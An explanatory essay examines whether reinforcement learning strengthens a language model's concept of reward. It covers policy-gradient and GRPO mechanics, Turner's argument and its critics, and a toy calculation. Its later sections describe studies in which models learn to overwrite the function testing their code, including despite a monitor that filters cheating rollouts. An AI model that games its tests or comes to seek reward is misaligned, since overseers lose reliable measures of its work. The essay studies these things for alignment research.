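# Whether a reward concept is reinforced only when it drives a model's choices

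## How reward changes a language model during training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does instead of showing it what it should have done. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after they have trained a neural network to predict text from a huge body of documents and, usually, to imitate example answers. The network attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

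A language model's training documents include textbooks and papers about reinforcement learning, so the model can explain reward just as it can explain tides. People disagree about what training does to the model's concept of reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, describes reward as a "cognition-updater" that reinforces whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. He and others conclude from this that training does not change a concept of reward that the model isn't using. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the update changes the network.

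### Rollouts and graders

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is called the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that turns states into action probabilities. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a model trained to reason, much of the rollout is chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before its answer, and every token of that working is also a sampled action.

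The grader is whatever produces the reward. It can be a short program, a learned reward model (a network trained to score text) or a language model that applies a written rubric. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code, exact matching for mathematical answers and checks on output format as typical programs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an early open reasoning model, says that the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded with the sum of two rule-based scores, one for the final answer and one for the format. The developers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models through reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way nobody intended. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later training stage of the full R1 did add learned preference scores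 for helpfulness and safety.

### The policy-gradient update

Most current methods elaborate one basic rule, the policy gradient. For a single sampled token it changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) write in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that the most commonly used estimate of the gradient is the product of the last two factors, averaged over a batch of samples. Multiplying this estimate by the remaining factor, $\alpha$, gives the step.

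The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled token rises as that weight increases. Adding a small positive multiple of the list to the weights makes that token more likely in that context. The list depends on the network, the text so far and the sampled token, but not on the reward.

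The advantage $A$ is a single number that measures how much better the action or the rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing under this rule. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the step. The learning rate $\alpha$ keeps every step small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a learning rate of one millionth for a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam also rescales the step for each weight, based on earlier gradients.

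Some tokens move more than others, even at the same advantage. The network's last layer produces a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability it had. A token that had probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 on its score, and one that had probability 0.2 gets a push of 0.8. So the rule acts most strongly where the model could easily have written something else. This fits with *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which found that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal, in models trained with three different algorithms.

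As *DeepSeekMath* explains, imitation training uses the same gradient with the multiplier fixed at 1, applied to text that somebody selected beforehand. Reinforcement learning applies it to the model's own samples, with a multiplier that can be negative.

Why use the advantage and not the reward itself? The oldest version of the method, REINFORCE, can do without the subtraction: in the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives for language models, every token's multiplier is simply the final reward. But suppose a grader gives 10 to poor answers and 11 to good ones. Raw reward would push up both, almost equally, and the useful difference of 1 would have to emerge from a lot of noise. Subtracting a baseline, meaning an estimate of the expected reward, fixes most of this. Nor does a baseline bias the result, provided that it doesn't depend on which action came up.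 Averaged over the policy's own choices, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward removes much of the noise in the updates. It doesn't change the average update, because the baseline multiplies a term whose average is zero.

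### Where the reward enters

In the formula, reward appears only inside $A$, which multiplies a change to the weights. The training software computes the reward after the model has written the text, and the model does not receive it as an input.

The everyday comparison to training a dog with biscuits obscures how reward changes a model. A dog that sits on command gets a biscuit, tastes it and comes to expect another. Ringer argues in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that no step in ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to eating the biscuit. The model acts, the episode ends, and the next episode begins with slightly different weights and no memory of the last one. Ringer instead compares training to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This comparison is right to leave out the biscuit, but it is less accurate about the mechanism, since a policy gradient calculates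 how to adjust every weight in one network rather than selecting among whole networks.

Information about scoring can still reach a model by other routes. A prompt may describe the rubric, or a coding agent may run the tests itself and read the results before it finishes. In both cases, what the model reads can affect later tokens like any other text, but the number that multiplies the gradient is not part of its input. Some less common designs, such as the decision transformer, do take a desired total reward as part of their input.

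### PPO and GRPO

Calculating the advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward, which the two best-known algorithms compute differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced for simulated robots and video games, trains a value function alongside the policy to predict how much reward will follow any partial rollout. In the simplest setting, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the model writes a token, that token's advantage is +0.4, while a token that leaves the prediction at 0.7 has an advantage of zero. PPO usually combines this change with the changes at many later steps.

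The price is a value model that is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, because the grader usually scores only the end of the text and the value model has to be accurate at every token. (Some implementations let the policy and the value function share weights, and then errors in value prediction also change the shared layers, which matters for internal concepts and comes up later.)

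*DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores each at the end, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale. Every token in the rollout gets the same $A_i$.

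If two of eight attempts at a problem are right and get a reward of 1, and the other six are wrong and get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token of a right attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. The +1.73 applies even to a false start that a right attempt later abandoned, and the −0.58 applies even to correct algebra in an attempt that slipped on the last line. Some developers skip the division, as in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which would make the two values +0.75 and −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out, the group contributes nothing to the policy update. The same is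 true if all eight succeed.

Both algorithms use clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the token was sampled. With a typical setting of 0.2, the incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage ends once that probability reaches 1.2 times its original value. A training system may take several steps on the same batch of rollouts, and on the first step clipping has no effect and the basic formula holds. Many recipes also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. At least in GRPO's original form, the advantage does not multiply the penalty's gradient, so a rollout with zero advantage can still change the weights slightly.

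GRPO and its variants now dominate training on checkable tasks, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026). Rollouts have also grown longer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical attempt at hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens.

After their initial training, some current models learn from other models as well as from reward. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes combining reinforcement learning with distillation from several teacher models. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and training moves its token probabilities toward a teacher's. The merger uses the teacher's probabilities instead of a grader's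 score, so an argument about policy gradients applies more directly to the specialists' training than to the merger.

### Credit assignment

Giving one reward to thousands of tokens is a crude way to handle credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions in a long series were responsible for its success or failure. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961. It distinguishes temporal credit assignment, which concerns actions spread over time, from structural credit assignment, which concerns the individual parameters of a network.

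The temporal problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. If such a rollout fails because of one bad tool call on the third turn, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later actions as heavily as the bad call.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that a policy gradient can attach a reward to every action that came before it because good actions still come out ahead on average, and the rest is noise that should cancel. For example, a stock phrase that doesn't affect whether the answer is right appears in both good and bad attempts, so training sometimes raises its probability and sometimes lowers it, and these changes average to zero. Checking the arithmetic appears more often in attempts that succeed, so it becomes more likely. The noise cancels only on average, so any finite batch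 leaves a remainder, and the stock phrase may become more or less likely by chance.

Finer methods estimate what each step contributed. In Zhang's account, the ideal comparison is to restore the exact situation before an action, try both that action and an alternative, and compare the rewards that follow. Less demanding substitutes include sampling several continuations from the middle of a solution, or training a model to score each reasoning step, which *DeepSeekMath* also tried.

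Backpropagation is the standard tool for structural credit assignment, which divides credit among the network's weights. It starts from the log-probability of the sampled token and works backward through the layers, computing how sensitive that log-probability is to each weight. These sensitivities are the long list of numbers in the update formula, and the advantage multiplies the whole list. Neither GRPO's group average nor PPO's value estimate measures which of the network's internal computations earned the reward. The division of credit among weights depends only on the sensitivities, which describe how a slight change to each weight would affect the token's probability.

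### Stored, active and used concepts

While a network processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. Roughly, a network represents a concept if its activations contain a pattern that appears when the concept is relevant and that later layers can use. Often the pattern is a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it.

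Researchers look for such patterns with probes, small predictors that they train on the activations. Zhang describes RED, a method that fits a linear regression to a reward model's hidden activations and estimates how much each token contributed to the total score. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but it can't show that the network's output depends on that information. To test that, a researcher has to erase or alter the pattern and check whether the output changes.

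A concept can be stored, active or used. Suppose a woman knows that the bakery near her office shuts at six. During a budget meeting she isn't thinking about the bakery, so the fact is only stored. At half past five she walks past the bakery and remembers when it closes, but she has bread at home and keeps walking. The fact is now active. The next day she has no bread, remembers the closing time and leaves work early because of it, so the fact is used. If she had wrongly believed that the bakery shut at eight, she would still have walked home as she did on the first day, but on the second day she would not have left work early.

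A language model has a stored concept if some input would activate the concept's pattern, even if the current input does not. The concept is active when its pattern is present in the current activations. The model uses the concept when the pattern affects which action it chooses, meaning that changing the pattern would change the next-token probabilities enough to matter. Whether a concept is active or used can change from one token to the next. For example, a model explaining the tides may use its concept of the moon to choose the word "moon", then choose the comma that follows without using the concept, even though its pattern is still active.

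## The claim that unused concepts are left alone

Alex Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022 to argue against the belief that a system which learns from reward will come to want reward. He had held this belief throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning, and he thought that many researchers treated it as true by definition. He argues that reward strengthens the thinking that led to an action. That thinking is usually about the task, so he sees no particular reason for an unused concept of reward to become a motive.

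### Pizza, trash and a blue wall

Turner argues mostly by example. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see friends", "the pizza shop is nearby", "it's time to take out my wallet", and "the slice is in front of me, so I should lift it to my mouth". Many of these thoughts become more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so credit assignment doesn't strengthen any thought about reward.

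Turner then changes only the diner's thoughts, so that the diner eats the same pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be and how it will activate the brain's reward circuitry. This time, credit assignment reinforces thoughts about reward because they are among the causes, and in future the diner will more often act to get reward. Turner calls this a path to wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward mechanism directly instead of doing the things that normally trigger it. He adds that even this diner has to think about the shop to walk into it, and those thoughts are reinforced too.

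The behavior and the reward are the same at both dinners, so someone who recorded only those could not tell which diner was learning to chase reward.

A diner might also eat for other reasons while thinking about reward. Turner writes that credit assignment could then connect the expectation of reward to the movement of the hand and so create a new motive. But he adds that this is only one of the directions in which values might form, and that the most direct route starts from decisions that reward already motivates. So he does not claim that an unused concept can gain nothing from training.

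The next example is an agent that a human trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the agent works, its network presumably represents the trash and the can, so each press strengthens rules like "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it". Suppose the agent then learns, correctly, that the button causes these updates, and considers pressing it. The agent can predict that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner questions why it would want that, since the prospect of an update has never influenced its decisions and training has therefore not strengthened any tendency to seek one.

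Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the agent might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. That would be a desire for power, not reward. An agent that hit the button by chance while exploring is a harder case, because the resulting update would make it more likely to hit the button again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. This is a concession, because it makes the agent's indifference to the button depend on what the agent happens to have tried.

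Turner also anticipates the question of why an agent wouldn't think, early in training, "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then grab it", and have that thought strengthened. He responds by asking why, if the room were blue, the agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then grab it". Reward and a blue wall are both present when the agent succeeds, and Turner wants a reason to expect thoughts about one and not the other.

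One weakness of the comparison is that the wall is blue whatever the agent does, so predictions about the wall can't help it choose between actions, while predictions about reward can. The clang of the can's lid would be a fairer comparison, because the lid clangs only when the agent succeeds. Turner's question would still apply, because an agent that learns from scratch could come to act on the clang, the trash or the reward, and we can't tell which just from knowing that reward drives the updates.

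### The argument as premises

Put as a list, the argument runs:

1. A policy-gradient update acts on the computations that produced the sampled action.
2. A concept that did not help to produce the action gets no credit from the update.
3. A model can do ordinary tasks well without consulting its concept of reward.
4. So having a concept of reward does not by itself make reward one of the model's motives.

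Some of Turner's critics accept premise 1 and deny only that it was new. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that the same idea was central to that paper's account of deception. In that account, a model understands its training process and uses that understanding to behave well. Training then strengthens the model because the behavior scored well. Premise 1 therefore counts against Turner's conclusion once a model uses what it knows about training.

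Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. In the pizza story, credit assignment identifies the responsible thoughts, but a policy gradient has no step that does this. Backpropagation computes only sensitivities, and an action's probability can be sensitive to a weight even if the computation behind that weight contributed nothing. Similarly, opening a closed tap changes the flow even though no water was coming through it. The pizza story can't settle whether an update would make an idle concept of reward start to influence actions, but this can be calculated.

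Premise 3 concerns tasks rather than updates, and it is plausible for an agent that picks up trash. Turner saw a complication with broad training. If an agent learns to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, while only mazes strengthen maze-solving. He added that the same training equally favors agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Language models train on a very broad range of tasks, so the complication applies to them more than to most systems.

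The words "by itself" make the conclusion modest. Olli Järviniemi, who wrote an admiring review of the essay, later regretted not saying more plainly that reward-seeking behavior is "totally compatible" with its point. He considers various forms of that behavior very likely. He takes from Turner the lesson that a model's interest in reward has to be argued for and isn't true by definition.

### Four meanings of "strengthened"

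Whether training "strengthens" a concept depends on which of at least four things the word means. We can illustrate these meanings with a model that writes code and represents the fact that hidden tests will score its work.

| Meaning | What would change in the coding model | Bearing of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is active more often | The internal pattern for "tests will score this" appears in more situations | Premises 1 and 2 don't rule it out, because an update made for another reason can cause it |
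| The concept gains influence over actions | The pattern changes which code the model writes | Premise 2 denies this for an unused concept; premise 3 says that ordinary tasks give the model little need to start using it |
| The model mentions the concept more often | The model writes "the tests will check this" more often | Premise 1 applies directly, because every written token is a sampled action |
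| The concept becomes a goal | The model wants high scores for their own sake | The conclusion is about this, and it takes more than influence |

How often a model mentions a concept, how much its choices depend on it, and how active it is internally can change separately. A model could pick up the habit of writing "let me make sure the tests pass" and produce the same code as before. It could also rely on beliefs about the tests without ever mentioning them. Training could also make the concept more active without affecting the output, because the early layers that activate it serve other purposes too, and training may adjust them for those purposes.

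A concept can also influence a choice without being the goal. The woman who left work early for the bakery used her knowledge of its closing time, but she wanted bread. Likewise, a model might use its beliefs about the tests to finish a task it would have pursued anyway.

Turner's pizza story passes over these differences. Within a few lines, he goes from thoughts that will trigger more often, to actions the diner takes because they promise reward, to a person who cares about reward intrinsically. Premises 1 and 2 support the step from triggering more often to influencing actions, at least when thoughts about reward guided what the diner did. The further step to caring about reward intrinsically needs an explanation of how a means becomes an end, which Turner doesn't give in the story.

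### Christiano's objections

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised several objections in the comments on the essay. He agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. But he argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whichever actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform just trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should usually find that policy. Turner's general answer to this kind of argument from selection is that selecting for reward also selects, equally hard, for whatever reliably goes along with reward.

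He had a more specific answer about exploration. In his example, an agent has so far received a reward of 1 for each raspberry it reached, and a maze now leads to a blueberry worth 100. A sufficiently reflective agent would realize that reaching the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and neglect raspberries, so it never enters the maze. Training can only use what the agent has done, so it never updates the agent toward blueberries. In the essay, Turner makes a similar point about people and cocaine. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume that the learner tries everything, which no sensible learner does.

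Jacob Cannell, another participant, found the raspberry agent implausible because an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning system, would go for the blueberry. Christiano thought exploration was irrelevant. Avoiding certain situations can keep an agent committed to its task only if reward and task completion match perfectly everywhere else, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that an agent might settle on the task, on reward or on both after its first few examples. If it settled on the task and became capable enough, it could then avoid cases where the two differ, just as he avoids addictive drugs.

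Christiano's argument is the stronger one for language model training. Graders make mistakes often enough that a model will encounter cases where reward and the task diverge, even without searching for them. Sampling many attempts at each problem also makes accidental exploits likely, and GRPO responds strongly to rare ones. If one rollout in a group of 64 scores 1 in an unintended way and the rest score 0, its advantage is about +7.9. To avoid this, the model would have to foresee the update and keep the exploit's probability close to zero. However, the update reinforces whatever produced the exploit, which may or may not have included a thought about the grader, so it doesn't necessarily push the model toward caring about reward.

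Christiano also doubted the evidence from people. Turner had pointed out that humans mostly don't chase their own reward signals. Christiano answered that human brains contain a good deal besides reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about systems trained on reward. Turner said that he wasn't claiming people are pure reinforcement learners. He had already written in the essay that some people do strongly value the signal itself, and that this was the strongest remaining evidence for reward-seeking agents.

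Christiano raised the objection that changed the essay. He asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, ever thinks about the meanings of words. If a network at first tracks only statistical associations between words, it has no thinking about meaning for training to strengthen, yet training produces some. Training might produce thinking about reward in the same way.

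Turner replied that he had never meant that training only reshuffles existing thoughts, since image classifiers emerge from random weights. He then tried to say which new computations to expect. If an agent gets reward for leaving a maze, the update might make it go right when the exit is on the right but not when there is a wall there. This requires the network to distinguish exits from walls, so training should build representations of the maze. Turner saw no similar pressure to represent the place in a computer where the reward is stored. His argument works well for mazes but is weaker for tasks where the best answer depends on the grader's tastes, because the policy then has to represent the grader too.

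Turner edited the essay in November 2022. He had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, which he called "not true in general" in the edit note. He changed the text to describe reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain situations. Turner told Christiano that his own earlier emphasis had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like the GPT-3 example.

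The edit weakens premise 1. If updates can build new computations, a policy that doesn't use its concept of reward today could still come to use it after a thousand more updates. The premise is then only a claim about what is easy to learn. A footnote in *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests that training changes a network more easily along lines of thought it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run from large furry animals in general.

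### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety from first principles*, thought the essay's title blurred the question of what the training algorithm optimizes with the question of what the trained policy tries to achieve. For a policy gradient, the answer to the first question is fairly clearly reward, while the second question is open. Ngo expected that most reinforcement learning researchers would answer sensibly if asked each one separately. He compared this to evolution. People don't aim at genetic fitness, but that is no reason to tell biologists that evolution doesn't select for it.

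Ngo's other objection bears more directly on unused concepts. Turner had originally written that reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward and reinforce them. Ngo answered that no magic is necessary, because a sufficiently intelligent policy will have a concept of reward from understanding machine learning and its own situation, and a deceptive one will think about reward a lot. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically". He explained that he had meant to deny that reward would automatically both spawn these thoughts and reinforce them. Thoughts about reward may well appear, he said, but training won't necessarily turn them into values.

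Ngo then argued that if training strengthens the valuing of reward as a means to other goals, that is already some reason to think reward could become a goal in its own right, unless the two kinds of value form by very different processes. He thought the line between them was not clear-cut in people. The essay leaves some room for this, because Turner expected intelligent agents to develop "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward". But he doubted that such values would come first or dominate, since he expected training to establish values about things like trash before any about reward.

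### The amendments of 2023 and 2025

In September 2023 Turner added a note clarifying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient algorithms, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn from sampled actions without using a simulation of the world to look ahead. This excludes systems with a built-in search for high reward. Turner had always granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that computes the action with the greatest expected reward, would pursue reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question on the same forum, reports a broader disagreement from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

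PPO and GRPO are both model-free policy gradient methods, so some critics are wrong to read the note as an admission that the argument doesn't apply to language models. But "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not how the resulting policy makes decisions. An algorithm that never looks ahead can still train a policy that does. For example, a reasoning model can plan in its chain of thought and write out a prediction of what the grader will accept.

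Turner's 2025 amendments matter more for language models. In 2022 he had admitted that starting from a pretrained language model changes an agent's initial computations in ways he had not analyzed. He has since added a note to his blue-wall reply, saying he had not understood that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He considers this an empirical question.

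His December 2025 follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, withdraws a related argument about timing. Turner had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to seek it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward circuitry, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now says that, by the essay's own reasoning, training can strengthen reward-seeking in them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously make reward what a model cares about most. One reader replied that it seemed quite natural for an AI to stumble into caring about literal reward.

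This change doesn't affect premises 1 and 2, but it removes the assumption that made them reassuring, which was that thoughts about reward would be absent while the model's values were forming. It also makes the blue wall a poor comparison, because a pretrained model has been trained on many passages that link an AI's behavior to its reward and hardly any that link that behavior to the color of a wall.

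### A gradient toward caring about reward

In the 2022 discussion, Wei Dai imagined an agent that learns from its reward and also sees it as a number. The agent is curious and notices that the number changes with its behavior. It asks itself whether it should try to increase the number, and answers no. Dai suggested that training would then make the agent slightly more likely to answer yes, since that is an easy way to raise expected reward.

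Pope replied that if the agent never tries answering yes, it is never rewarded for that answer, so policy gradients have nothing to strengthen. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, disagreed. If a single weight in the network sets how hard the agent tries for reward, backpropagation computes a gradient for that weight as it does for any other. Gray expected the resulting update to increase the weight, even if the agent had not yet tried a new kind of action.

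Turner thought that Gray had assumed what was hardest to establish. A network might have no such weight, and even if it had one, simpler habits could already produce most of the rewarded behavior without it. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees gains almost nothing from also reasoning that lollipops bring reward. The update rule supports Turner's point, since it barely reinforces an action that is already nearly certain, and that small update is split among all the computations that could have raised the action's score. The update is much larger on a hard problem, where the model often fails.

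Turner also told Gray that if a network did contain machinery that chose actions for the sake of reward, he expected it to favor rewarded actions and training to strengthen it "into a substantial influence". He mostly doubted that such machinery would exist at the start, and his guess about the gradient concerned freshly initialized networks. A pretrained language model, by contrast, may already have some habit of acting on what a grader wants, in which case Turner and Gray expect much the same thing. If it has only the concept, occasionally active but with no effect on its actions, the outcome depends on whether the gradient can connect the concept to those actions.

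## Whether an active but unused concept can be put to use

A policy with only two weights is enough to test the premise that a concept without influence gets no credit. The policy receives an input $x$ and chooses between actions A and B. The concept's activity is $h = u \cdot x$, so the weight $u$ controls how strongly the concept forms. The policy's preference for A is $w \cdot h$, so the weight $w$ controls how much influence the concept has. With two actions, the softmax function gives A the probability

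$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wh}}.$$

If $w$ is zero, the policy picks A half the time, however active the concept is. The concept is then active but unused.

### The updates for influence and formation

To get the updates, we differentiate the log-probability of the sampled action. Its derivative with respect to the preference, which we can call $g$, is $1 - p$ if the policy sampled A and $-p$ if it sampled B. The preference changes at the rate $h$ as $w$ changes, and at the rate $wx$ as $u$ changes. With learning rate $\alpha$ and reward $r$, the updates are

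$$\Delta w = \alpha \, r \, g \, h, \qquad \Delta u = \alpha \, r \, g \, w \, x.$$

We can leave out the baseline, since it doesn't change the average update. The update for influence has the concept's activity as a factor, and the update for formation has the concept's existing influence as a factor.

Take $x = 1$ and $u = 1$, so $h = 1$, and let $w = 0$. The learning rate is 0.1, and the reward is +1 for A and −1 for B. Since $w$ is zero, $p$ is 0.5. If the policy samples A, $w$ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. If it samples B, the reward and $g$ are both negative, so $w$ also rises by 0.05. In both cases $u$ does not change, because its update is multiplied by $w$, which is zero.

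On the next step, $w$ starts at 0.05 and rises by roughly another 0.05, and $u$ now moves too, by about 0.0025. After 20 average steps, $w$ is about 1.0, $u$ is about 1.4, and the policy picks A about 80% of the time.

So premise 2 is false as it stands. The concept had no influence on the first choice, but the first update gave it influence over the next one. In the earlier comparison with a closed tap, $w$ is the tap and $h$ is the water pressure behind it. The gradient measures the effect of opening the tap slightly, which is nonzero when there is pressure behind it.

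The same formulas cover the other combinations of activity and influence, again with $x = 1$:

| Concept before the update | $u$ | $w$ | Average change in $w$ | Average change in $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active but unused | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Inactive, with a route to the action | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Inactive, with no route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active and used | 1 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Turner's conclusion holds fully only when the concept is inactive and has no route to the action. An inactive concept could still have a route if, for example, the model acts on its beliefs about graders in some tasks but doesn't think of the grader in this one. Training can then lead the model to think of the grader in this task too.

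This settles part of the dispute between Pope and Gray. Pope was right that training can't strengthen an action the agent never takes. But training can connect a concept to an action the agent already takes for other reasons, or at random, which is closer to what Gray expected.

Longer routes are harder to open. If the concept could reach the action only through two weights in a row, and both were zero, neither would move, since each weight's update is multiplied by the other weight. But language models have many short routes, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers read. Their weights are also rarely exactly zero. The Adam optimizer scales up the steps of weights whose gradients have been small, so $u$ may lag behind $w$ by less than expected from these numbers.

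Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "wait" and tries another approach. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text and found a direction in its activations that tended to appear shortly before a backtrack. Adding more of this direction caused backtracking in a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, but never in the base model itself. The base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning apparently connected it to backtracking.

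The reasoning model learned by imitating another model's text, without reinforcement learning. Imitation uses the same gradient, though, so the two-weight calculation still applies. The direction is only part of the mechanism for backtracking, since the model sometimes backtracked without it and often didn't when it was present. The direction may also have another function in the base model, in which case it was unused only for backtracking.

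### Which concepts gain influence

In the two-weight example A always pays. Suppose instead that A pays in half of the contexts and B in the other half, and that the concept is equally active in all of them. The average push on $w$ is +0.05 where A pays and −0.05 where B pays, so the expected gain is zero. Single updates still move $w$ up or down, and it can drift by chance. In general, starting from $w = 0$, the average change is

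$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[h\,s],$$

where $s$ is +1 in contexts where A pays and −1 in contexts where B pays. A concept gains influence if its activity goes along with which action pays.

"I am being scored", like Turner's blue wall, is the same in every training problem, so it can't help a model tell which answer is right on which problem. A belief that varies between problems, such as "the checker wants A", can help. If this belief is active exactly where A is rewarded and inactive elsewhere, the average push on $w$ is 0.025. If the network also represents the opposite belief, as a negative value of $h$, the push is the full 0.05. If the belief is wrong in a quarter of cases, the push falls by half.

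For some choices, such as whether to check the arithmetic, the same option is nearly always rewarded. "I am being scored" can gain influence over these choices, but so can anything else that is active throughout training, in proportion to how active it is. To single out the thought of being scored, training would need contexts in which nobody scores the model and a different action is rewarded. Reinforcement learning has no such contexts, because the grader scores every rollout. A constant thought can also become informative in combination with something that varies, for instance if the network represents "I am being scored, and I can edit the tests".

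We can now correct premise 2. A policy gradient tends to give influence to any active concept whose activity correlates with which action is rewarded, even if the concept had no influence before. But it strengthens the concept's formation only through the influence the concept already has. Turner's original wording, in which reward reinforces the computations that produced the action, fits the update for $u$ but not the one for $w$.

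Credit can even go to something that contributes nothing to success. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion weights on programming problems, and left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its code. In some runs, a perfect monitor removed from the update every rollout that got its reward by overwriting the tests. The model still tried to overwrite them more often as training went on. The monitor kept rollouts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, since these didn't count as cheating. Among the remaining rollouts, overwriting therefore tended to go along with reward, although the correct solutions would have passed without it.

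Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, measured something close to the contrast between "I am being scored" and "the checker wants A". They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and gave them write access to the test function. For each of several concepts, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, with the concept present in only one sentence of each pair. They used the average difference in activations between the paired sentences as the concept's direction. The "evaluation awareness" pairs contrast performing for an observer with simply solving the problem. The "shortcut" pairs contrast gaming a metric with doing the work. For example, someone might close support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures.

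As the models learned to cheat, activity along the shortcut direction rose with the rate of cheating. A rollout that cheated scored higher on this direction than one that didn't 97% of the time. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi and stayed almost flat in Llama, which is roughly what the calculation predicts for a thought that applies to every problem.

The match is loose, though. Both sentences in a shortcut pair state what the metric rewards, so the difference between them captures something closer to a willingness to exploit the metric than a belief about what it rewards. The scores could also have risen because text about rewriting tests activates the direction, whether or not the direction influenced the decision. Wu and Tang also extracted the directions again after training and found them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals. Reinforcement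 learning had therefore not reorganized how these models represent the concepts, but it remains unclear how strongly the concepts influence choices.

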